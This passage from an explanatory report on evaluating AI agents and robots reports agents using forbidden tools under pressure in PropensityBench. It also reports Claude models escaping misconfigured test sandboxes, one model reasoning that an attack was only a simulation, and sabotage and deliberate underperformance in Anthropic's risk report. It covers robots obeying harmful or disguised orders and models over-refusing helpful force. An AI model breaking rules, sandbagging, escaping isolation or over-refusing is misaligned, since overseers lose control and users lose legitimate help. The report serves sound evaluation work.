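Thresholds also need a margin because capabilities grow between tests. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold in six months. Feng and colleagues raise a different objection, that a pass or fail doesn't show how much help the agent needed.

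### Modelling a tendency

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes a way to measure tendencies as systematically as capabilities. It starts from a standard curve that psychologists use to analyse exams:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability of success.
- θ is the ability of the person or system.
- b is the difficulty of the task.
- a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them.

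A system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. With a = 1, a system whose ability is two points above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a system two points below it succeeds 12% of the time. METR's time horizon is the 50% point on a similar curve, with task length as the measure of difficulty.

On this curve, more ability always helps. A tendency is different because a system can have too much or too little of it. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system picks the $500 gamble, which is worth $5 on average, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

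To describe this, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A × σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ))

- θ is now the strength of the tendency.
- l and u are the lower and upper limits of the "ideal band" for the task.
- σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the curve used above.
- k sets the steepness. It equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, so narrow bands have steeper sides.
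- A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

In the money example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, a system in the middle of the band, at −1, always chooses correctly. A system at the upper limit of 1 chooses correctly about 54% of the time, and one at 3 only about 4%. Moving the upper limit to infinity turns the formula back into the exam curve, so ability is the special case in which having more of the trait never makes a correct choice less likely.

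The idea fits the database agent well. It might guess that a storage volume is disposable and delete it if it has too little caution, or ask about every query and repair nothing if it has too much. The right amount of caution depends on the task, since an agent working on a throwaway copy can guess safely.

### How well the model works

The researchers tested twelve language models on four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They used easy questions so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency more than a lack of skill. They then instructed each model to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths, and estimated its tendency from its answers. The correlation between the instructed and measured tendency was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency.

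This suggests that the method detects real shifts in behaviour. It also shows how easily instructions can change a tendency. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, so a company that rewrites its agent's instructions should test the agent again.

Information about tendencies improved predictions of success only slightly. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions each model would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks the program had not seen, adding tendencies to capabilities raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. There was no clear gain on benchmarks it had already seen.

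Exams may be a poor way to look for a large effect, because they give a model few chances to be reckless. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks, which is plausible, but these results don't show it.

### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents' tendencies in simulated workplaces. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. The agent has a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do.

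The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. As long as it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. It has up to 12 turns before the first message and after each one, and it fails if it uses the forbidden tool even once. Each scenario runs separately under each of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of more power, and signs that nobody is checking. This makes 5,874 tasks.

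The tools are simulated, so the test can measure whether a model would try something it lacks the skill to do by itself. The table shows how often six of the twelve models used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it were the same.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
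| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the models about the rules would not have revealed this difference either, because on average they recognised that the tool was forbidden in more than 99% of scenarios.

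The effect of the names suggests that some models were reacting to alarming words more than to the consequences described. This matters in practice because real software seldom labels dangerous functions so clearly. For example, the command that wiped PocketOS's data was an ordinary request to delete a volume.

Pressure may not explain the whole increase. A run with pressure could last 13 times as long as one without, so the model had more chances to fail and more time to learn that the safe tool would never work. But many models used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message arrived, which suggests that the messages had an effect.

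### From the test to real use

Sehwag and colleagues designed every scenario to be tempting, and nobody knows how often such situations arise at work, so these rates don't measure how often agents misbehave there. An agent with o3's rate of 10.5% would break the rules about once in 95,000 tasks if it met such a situation in one of every 10,000 tasks, and about once in 950 if it met one in every 100. Tests of self-driving software in dangerous scenarios have the same limitation.

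The benchmark also offers fewer options than most jobs. An agent whose tool keeps failing can only keep trying, give up or break the rule, while at work it could often ask a colleague or find another method. This could make models look worse than they are. But a model that recognises an artificial test may behave better than it would at work, as may have happened in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios.

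The models are also out of date, since all twelve had appeared by 2025. The benchmark's lasting contribution is its method, especially its comparison of the same model with and without pressure. An evaluator could make the scenarios more realistic by building them from a company's own records, using the real names of its tools and the problems its agents encounter.

### Inspecting an agent's code

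A company can also examine what it has set an agent up to do. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this by inspecting the code of ten applications rather than running them. The applications were built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and the researchers rated five features as giving lower, middle or higher autonomy.

| Feature | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
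|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Coordination between agents | Fixed in advance | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Monitoring | Displays or explanations for users | No logs |

Much of this depends on a few settings that control whether an agent may run code, whether the code runs in an isolated container, and whether the agent waits for a person. Eight of the ten applications received the highest rating for actions. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, which here means that at least some of their agents never consulted the user.

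Three researchers rated each application. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least about what actions the agents could take, at only 0.30, because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software. Knowing what an agent can do is most important before limiting its permissions.

Inspecting an agent without running it takes few resources and cannot cause an accident, but it cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only when the agent runs. It may also miss permissions recorded elsewhere. At PocketOS, reading the agent's code might have revealed that it could contact the cloud provider, but someone would have had to check the agent's token to learn that it could delete live data.

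### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how a user and an agent work together in practice. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI model stands by to help the agent:

1. The evaluator sets a target, such as repairing 90% of the faults in a test database.
2. The agent first works alone. If it reaches the target, it gets the highest of the five autonomy levels.
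3. If it falls short, the user starts answering requests for approval. If that is not enough, the user also gives advice, and then shares more of the work in each later round.
4. The evaluator assigns a level according to the help the agent needed to reach the target.

Suppose an agent repairs 70% of the faults alone, 75% with a user's approvals and 92% with a user's advice. It would be at Level 3, where the user acts as a consultant. Evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect the agent to reach.

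The result would help a company decide how many people to assign to an agent. But it fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because the least help an agent needs depends largely on its skill. ExxonMobil's drilling-data agent might succeed alone in such a test, yet the company requires it to work under supervision. An assisted evaluation therefore measures how much autonomy an agent could use, which may differ from how much its settings allow.

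The target also measures only success. An agent that repaired 95% of the faults but deleted a healthy table would pass. Evaluators could correct this by setting a limit on the damage an agent may do and recording whether the user's help prevented any.

### Whether safety scores merely follow capability

A safety test is of limited use if it only measures general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for this. They collected language models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the single combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among the 26 chat models. They then measured how closely the models' ranks on this combined score matched their ranks on a safety benchmark.

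Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench, where an AI model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the average correlation between one capability benchmark and another was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore raise its scores on these two tests by building a more capable model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

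An improvement in a safety score can be valuable even if the score correlates strongly with capability. If harm comes from too little skill, a good safety score should rise with capability, as it does when a self-driving car gets better at detecting pedestrians. The correlation becomes misleading when a company uses the score as evidence about misuse or bad tendencies, which more skill may not reduce. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

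Later work on tendencies found a much weaker link. Sehwag and colleagues compared their results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, and found a correlation of about 0.10. They concluded that general capability is largely separate from safety under pressure. If so, more capable models will not become safer under pressure unless developers work on that specifically.

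But the evidence for that conclusion is thin. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The capability measure is also imperfect, because it reflects people's preferences as well as what models can do. The two studies used the same leaderboard, one as a test of alignment and the other as a test of capability, which shows how loosely the field uses both terms.

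### Four tests of one coding agent

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent repair its customer database. Each test would answer a different question about it.

| Test | What the company would do | What it could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Plant faults in a copy of the database and count the repairs | Whether the agent can do the job | Whether it would take a dangerous shortcut |
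| Tendency | Make the safe repair fail and leave a forbidden shortcut available | How often it breaks the rule in that situation | How often the situation arises at work |
| Code inspection | Read the agent's settings and list its tools | What the agent's developers allow it to do | What it would actually do, and what its login keys unlock |
| Assisted evaluation | Add human help until the agent reaches a target | How much help it needs to succeed | Whether busy staff would give the same help |

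The company should probably start by checking the code and the login keys. This takes little effort, and if the agent has no way to delete live data, its tendency to take shortcuts matters much less. The capability test would then show whether the agent is worth using. If the job requires permission to delete, the company also needs to run the tendency test, using its own tool names and realistic deadlines.

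A government worried about criminals using the same model should start with the capability results, because none of the company's other results would apply to an agent that a criminal set up.

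## General-purpose models that control robots

A company that has tested a coding agent on its database could connect the same model to a robot arm. The database results would be a poor guide to how safely the model would control the arm, because a model that handles files carefully may still mishandle a hot stove. But researchers can keep the model the same and change what it controls to see which dangers come from the model and which from the machine.

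### From camera images to movement

Most of these robots divide the work between several programs. A general-purpose model uses an instruction and camera images to make a plan. A second model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns each step of the plan into movements of the arms and hands. A controller carries out these movements by sending commands to the motors many times a second, and can also keep the robot balanced and limit its speed and force.

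Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the planning part back to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model could work out, for example, that a robot cleaning up a spill must first fetch a rag. Engineers could connect Google DeepMind's (2025) first Gemini model for robot planning to the low-level controllers they already had. General chat models now do this planning too. The robot maker Figure uses OpenAI's models for it, according to Epoch AI.

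The main reason for the division is speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Current language models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. An arm moving at 25 cm a second would travel at least 60 cm between commands, so a faster system has to react if a child runs up to the arm.

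OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not need the middle layer, because it can specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper itself. But it pauses for seconds at a time between movements, which rules out most practical tasks.

Berman and colleagues found that a model's results depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. They paused the simulation while the models worked out each command, so slow responses did not hurt their results. Even so, the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it steered a simulated arm directly, and several completed none. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Models did far better on the kitchen tasks when they supervised a VLA, but the VLA usually did even better alone.

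Better control software can also make a robot more capable without a new model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment by Robocurve, a company that tests robots. Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with new ones, which let it send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A safety test of the model alone would not have shown that improvement.

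### Results in factories and simulations

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into physical actions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate.

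This is a real factory job, but a narrow one, with known parts and a fixed destination. If the rate applied to each bracket, a robot that handled 1,000 a day would get 40 wrong. A misplaced bracket wastes time but seldom hurts anyone, so the figure measures usefulness rather than safety.

Language models do less well at varied work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine of them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct it while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted them in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

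The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of four tasks: playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed a total of five dishes. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

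Longer jobs are harder. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* covers Robots' Last Exam, a test published on November 28, 2026, with 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and similar places. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows when it controlled free-floating grippers. None of the nine models finished any when they had to use the arms and joints of a simulated Astribot S1. Both versions required the same knowledge, so the difference in results came from the robot's physical limits.

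All such scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a 42-task benchmark called RoboDojo even though it struggled with precise movements. It did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and the benchmark had enough of those to put it first. Real places also differ from test sites in unexpected ways. Fauna Robotics had taught its robot to walk on almost every surface, but a thick, high-friction carpet still tripped it up.

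### Safe movement and safe decisions

A robot can hurt someone by moving badly, for example by swinging an arm into a person's face. It can also move perfectly but do something it should not, such as put a soft toy on a hot stove.

Engineers have good tools for the first problem. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a paper on risks and policy, list several that researchers developed over decades. One is the control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a machine out of dangerous states. A simple version limits how fast an arm may approach a person:

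v ≤ k(d − D)

- v is the speed at which the gap is closing.
- d is the distance between the arm and the person.
- D is the smallest distance allowed.
- k sets how sharply the arm must slow down.

With D at 10 cm and k at 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 50 cm per second from 60 cm away and 10 cm per second from 20 cm away, and it may not come closer than 10 cm. The controller enforces these limits whatever the model commands. Like the distance check in a car, it needs a correct measurement of the gap, and it cannot stop a person from walking into the arm.

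A controller that limits speed, force and contact with people would not stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. The movement is nearly the same as in "Put the plate on the stove", one of the kitchen tasks in Berman and colleagues' tests, and the arm can do it slowly, with little force and without touching anyone. An engineer could ban the gripper from the area around the stove, but then the robot could not cook. To allow the plate and refuse the toy, the system has to recognise the object, detect that the stove is on and account for what heat does to fabric, and it depends on the model for that judgement.

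### Tests of physical judgement

ASIMOV, a series of tests that Google DeepMind began in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure this judgement. The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of orders, set in dozens of scenes, that disguise an unsafe request. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

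That cuts the failure rate from 18% to 0.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who kept rewording a harmful order would have an even chance of success after about 140 tries. The score also doesn't measure whether the model follows harmless orders, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

Google DeepMind also added a method that reviews the robot's reasoning as the robot acts. The company reports that, with this method, the robot safely completed 33% more tasks near obstacles and 43% more near people. A 43% gain could be a rise from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%, so it shows progress but not how safe the robot now is.

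In its RoboHarm test, published in September 2026, Robocurve gave plain, undisguised instructions to three systems that controlled the same pair of real robot arms. The tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a power bank into a pot of water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each system received each instruction 20 times. Tom's Hardware reports the results in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

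| System | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed | Share of attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |

All 20 of Fable's refusals were on the doll task. On the other four tasks, Fable and Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials. The doll task had the only instruction that named a violent act and the only target that looked human, so we cannot tell from the test which one Fable reacted to. MolmoAct2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that cannot answer in words, so its low score reflects clumsiness rather than caution.

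Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* suggests that a system better at following instructions may also be more willing to follow unsafe ones, but the results could be explained more simply by a difference in skill. Excluding the doll, Fable and Astra were about equally willing, but Astra completed 43 of its 78 attempts and Fable 34 of 80. Astra also scored higher than Fable 5.1 in the Artificial Analysis test, by 46.1 to 29.1. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but when a model will do whatever it is told, more skill means more completed harm. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* makes the same point about the toaster, where Fable succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts and Astra in 7. Clumsiness prevented most of the harm, but models will become more skilled.

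RoboHarm used one wording per task and only five scenes, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary use. But an earlier study, Lindahl (2025), found the same weakness in other settings. It reports that every model it tested failed, and that the models overwhelmingly approved an order to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

Telling a model to avoid harm can also stop it from helping. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) describes experiments in which models planned forceful movements for a robot. The experimenters told the models to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being, and to produce no plan if they might break it. This reduced harmful uses of force but also blocked helpful ones. For instance, chest compressions can crack a rib, so a robot that refused to use any force that might injure someone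 could not help a person whose heart had stopped. As with requests to find software flaws, the same act can help or harm, and a camera image may not show which it will do.

### Harm without human hands

A criminal who asks a chatbot for a plan still has to carry it out or find somebody who will, and that person may lack the skill, lose their nerve or call the police. A robot that follows orders removes this obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, predicts that any robot connected to the internet may soon be available to AI agents as a tool. An intruder with a stolen password could then move physical objects as well as delete records.

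In the laboratory trial with novices, AI models supplied knowledge, but people still had to do the work by hand. Robots might change that. Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 include moving liquid with a pipette, but this is only one step, and models that cannot finish a single workflow in a simulated robot body are unlikely to manage eight weeks of laboratory work. For now, the need for human hands still protects people from most plans to misuse biology. That protection depends on robots lacking skill, however, and companies are spending heavily to make them more capable. Laboratories can also keep their robots off the internet, lock up dangerous materials and limit who can give the robots orders.

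### One model in many robots

Robots that run the same model tend to make the same mistake, while human workers make different ones. Two Waymo cars, for example, made the same mistake when they hit the same pickup truck. Different kinds of robots can also share a mistake if they run the same model. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls both Apollo 2, which has five-fingered hands, and a two-armed robot with simple grippers.

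Suppose each of N robots has a probability p of causing an accident on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' accidents. The average number of accidents a day is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how much the daily number swings around that average, is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If p is one in 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots averages one accident a day. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 if the accidents are independent, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 3.3. With 100,000 robots, the average is 100 accidents a day, and the standard deviation is 10 if they are independent but 316 with the same small correlation. The daily number of accidents in a large fleet is therefore fairly predictable when the robots fail independently, whereas a shared weakness produces many quiet days and a few terrible ones,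 and the quiet days can make the fleet look safer than it is.

One advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can fix every robot. Operators can reduce the risk of spreading a fault by sending each update to a few robots first. This catches faults that appear quickly, but not those that appear only in rare situations, such as with a new type of stove whose burners do not glow. A speed limiter with its own sensors would help with collisions, but it would not stop any robot in the fleet from putting a toy on a hot burner.

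### Whether existing machine safety covers the problem

Perlo and colleagues see an "alarming policy vacuum" around AI systems with bodies. They argue that current rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are not enough because they don't suit highly autonomous machines or machines that keep learning.

Factories have kept people safe around powerful machines for decades with fences, speed limits and emergency stops. These measures don't depend on what kind of software controls the machine. They would protect against most of the danger in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, where the robot does one job in a place its operators control.

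Established safety practice for robots relies on knowing what the machine will do. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripts or a human operator's movements, so an engineer can check their tasks in advance. Nobody can list everything a household robot might be asked to do. A fence can't protect someone the robot is helping out of bed. Emergency stops are also less dependable for humanoids, which fall over when they lose power and may land on someone nearby.

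The reply therefore holds for movement in controlled workplaces but not for decisions in open ones, where the claim of neglect is much stronger. Ordinary commercial pressure will probably not close that gap. Customers will reject a robot that breaks their dishes, so its maker has a strong reason to fix its grip, but a robot that obeys a dangerous order from its owner may draw no complaints until someone is hurt. Even for movement, Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more injuries at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived, although a faster pace of work could also explain such a rise.

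### Scoring the model or the body

Regulators and insurers may want a simple way to rank these systems. A scheme might have four tiers, from lowest to highest: agents that only write text, agents that edit files with backups, agents that change live systems or send money, and agents that move machines. This ranking seems sensible because machines can injure people, and an injury can't be reversed by restoring a backup.

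Such a scheme scores the robot's body but not the model that controls it. Connecting Fable 5.1 to a robot arm would move it from the first tier to the fourth without any change to the model. This is partly reasonable, since weight, speed and reach largely determine how badly a machine can hurt someone. But the scheme would put a light arm bolted to a table in the same tier as a forklift. It would also give Fable and Astra the same score on the same arm, although one always refused to stab the doll and the other almost never refused. And it would put an agent that could erase a hospital's records in a lower tier than a robot that sorts brackets.

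The risk formula for cars separates these factors better. The robot's body mostly sets the severity of harm, the model's judgement and skill affect how often dangerous actions occur, and an independent controller can bring some of those actions under control. Exposure depends on the place, so the same robot is riskier in a busy kitchen than in a fenced area. An insurer would have to rescore the robot whenever its owner changed the model, rewrote the control software or moved the robot to another room.

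## Building the case that a system is safe enough

An insurer can score a robot's risk, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is low enough and justify the decision. One way to justify it is with a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

Suppose a taxi company claims that its cars can stop even if the main brake computer fails. Its evidence is a report on 500 tests in which engineers cut the computer's power. The company has to explain why a loss of power represents the ways the computer can fail. If the computer can also fail by sending wrong commands, the argument fails even though the evidence is sound. Engineers call such a fact a defeater.

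*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of automated vehicles can no longer rely on test reports alone, because nobody can specify in advance everything that will happen on the road. Developers also need to explain how the reports together show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and what assumptions that conclusion depends on. Many manufacturers publish safety reports that only imply this reasoning. The self-driving company Aurora has published an outline of its argument without the supporting evidence.

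### A safety case for the taxi

In this example, the taxi serves one city's streets at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), except in heavy rain. The top claim of its safety case is that the risk of operating under these conditions is not unreasonable. Loba and colleagues prefer this wording to calling the vehicle "safe", which many people take to mean that nothing can go wrong. Six narrower claims could support the top claim.

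| Claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays inside its domain | Map limits, weather rules and tests with closed roads | Cars enter a flooded street that no forecast predicted |
| Electronic faults rarely lead to harm | Tests in which engineers introduce faults | Two backup systems share one power supply |
| The software copes with known dangerous situations | Track and simulator tests of each situation | The simulator gives the software better information than real sensors do |
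| Unknown dangerous situations are rare enough | Long periods of driving that reveal no new ones | The company expands to streets of a different kind |
| Total harm stays below a stated limit | Crash records compared with human drivers' | An update changes how the car drives |
| The company finds and fixes problems | Audits and incident records | Incidents continue after a fix, as with Waymo's cars and school buses |

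ISO 26262 contributes most to the claim about electronic faults. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, so it supports the claims about known and unknown situations. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies to the whole safety case. It gives criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable, but Loba and colleagues point out that it doesn't provide a process or requirements for constructing the argument.

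To fill that gap, they propose a general structure, which draws on a detailed argument from a German project on automated trucks. A "product argument" covers the vehicle, and a "process argument" covers the company, including its safety culture and its choice of standards. The company needs to justify that choice because no agreed list of standards exists and new ones often appear. Otherwise, it could pick the standards it finds easiest to meet.

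The product argument uses a global limit on risk, which applies to the fleet's overall record, and scenario limits, which apply to particular situations. The taxi needs both because it meets so few people in wheelchairs that it could be much too likely to hit them and still have a low average injury rate.

Loba and colleagues also want a "soundness argument", which explains why anyone should trust the rest of the case. It might describe independent reviews or a deliberate search for defeaters. This matters because small doubts about each claim add up. If a company is 95% confident in each of the six claims, and the claims could fail independently, the chance that all six are true is about 74%.

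Better driving strengthens most of the taxi's case. For a coding agent, more skill can make the case weaker.

### Three arguments for a coding agent

The top claim in the agent's safety case might be that the agent poses no unreasonable risk of destroying or leaking customers' records while it repairs one company's database. Three arguments could support this claim, each based on a different view of how capability relates to risk.

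| Argument | View of capability and risk | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the agent can't do the harm | Harm grows with skill | Repeated failure in demanding tests | A better model, better tools or deliberate underperformance |
| Safeguards: outside limits prevent the harm | People can reduce risk without reducing skill | Tests of permissions, isolation, monitoring and backups | A wrong setting or an unknown gap |
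| Tendency: the agent is very unlikely to do it | Risk depends on how the agent uses its skill | Tests that offer a harmful shortcut, and records of real use | Different behaviour outside the tests |

The inability argument cannot rule out simple deletion, because an agent that can repair the database can also write a command to wipe it. The argument can only rule out harm that takes more skill than the job, such as harm that depends on finding an unknown flaw in the software that isolates the agent.

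Even then, the argument becomes weaker as models improve. Suppose a skilled person would need 200 hours to find such a flaw, and the best model has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 200 hours in about ten months. Uncertainty in METR's human task times widens this estimate to between 6 and 15 months. A model would also succeed occasionally before its horizon reached 200 hours, so a cautious company would retest before then.

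Anthropic (2025) included a limit of this kind in a pilot risk report. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which the report's argument would also apply to a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Under the safeguards argument, a company can use a very capable agent, but only if every important limit is in place wherever the agent runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where one was missing. An AI model later searched the chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had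 thought, and it corrected its February risk report.

Isolation can also fail because of a setup error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three break-ins by Claude models to a wrongly configured test environment that let them reach the internet. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began checking its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A safety case therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is well designed and that it is switched on and working.

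The tendency argument could, in principle, hold however skilled a system becomes. Its weakness is that the evidence comes largely from tests, and a model may behave better in tests than in real use. In one of the 2026 incidents, a model instead behaved worse when it believed it was in a simulation. According to the letter, which quotes Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

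A company can combine the three arguments so that one still holds if another fails. But a large improvement in the model could weaken all three at once. The new model might have the dangerous skill, find gaps in the safeguards that its predecessor missed, and recognise tests more reliably. Multiplying three small chances of failure would then greatly understate the risk.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

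Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts to make such a case for a whole company. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those only staff can use, and considers safeguards alongside the models' abilities and behaviour. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report rates four kinds of catastrophic risk, and its main arguments differ for each.

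| Risk | Main support for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Tendency, with support from inability and safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Inability | Very low |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
| Someone makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon | Inability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

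The sabotage section shows how the arguments can support one another. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, consistent goals. It also argues that the model could not have undermined the tests behind that conclusion and has limited ability to reason covertly or carry out long software tasks. Monitoring and security controls provide further protection.

In Anthropic's account, risk also increases with capability and autonomy, though models' tendencies and safeguards can reduce it. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably perform complex tasks and people closely review their work. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider sabotage highly plausible, and the likelihood would depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

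The section on automated research has much less support. METR examined it in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers, so the model was far from automating research in any important field. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to show what the model could not do.

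The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been answering an easier or different question, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input on whether to rule out a higher risk level. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that no participant thought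 the model had reached the threshold. After objecting, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct that statement.

METR's further objection, which a better survey wouldn't have resolved, was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Showing that full automation was impossible would not rule this out.

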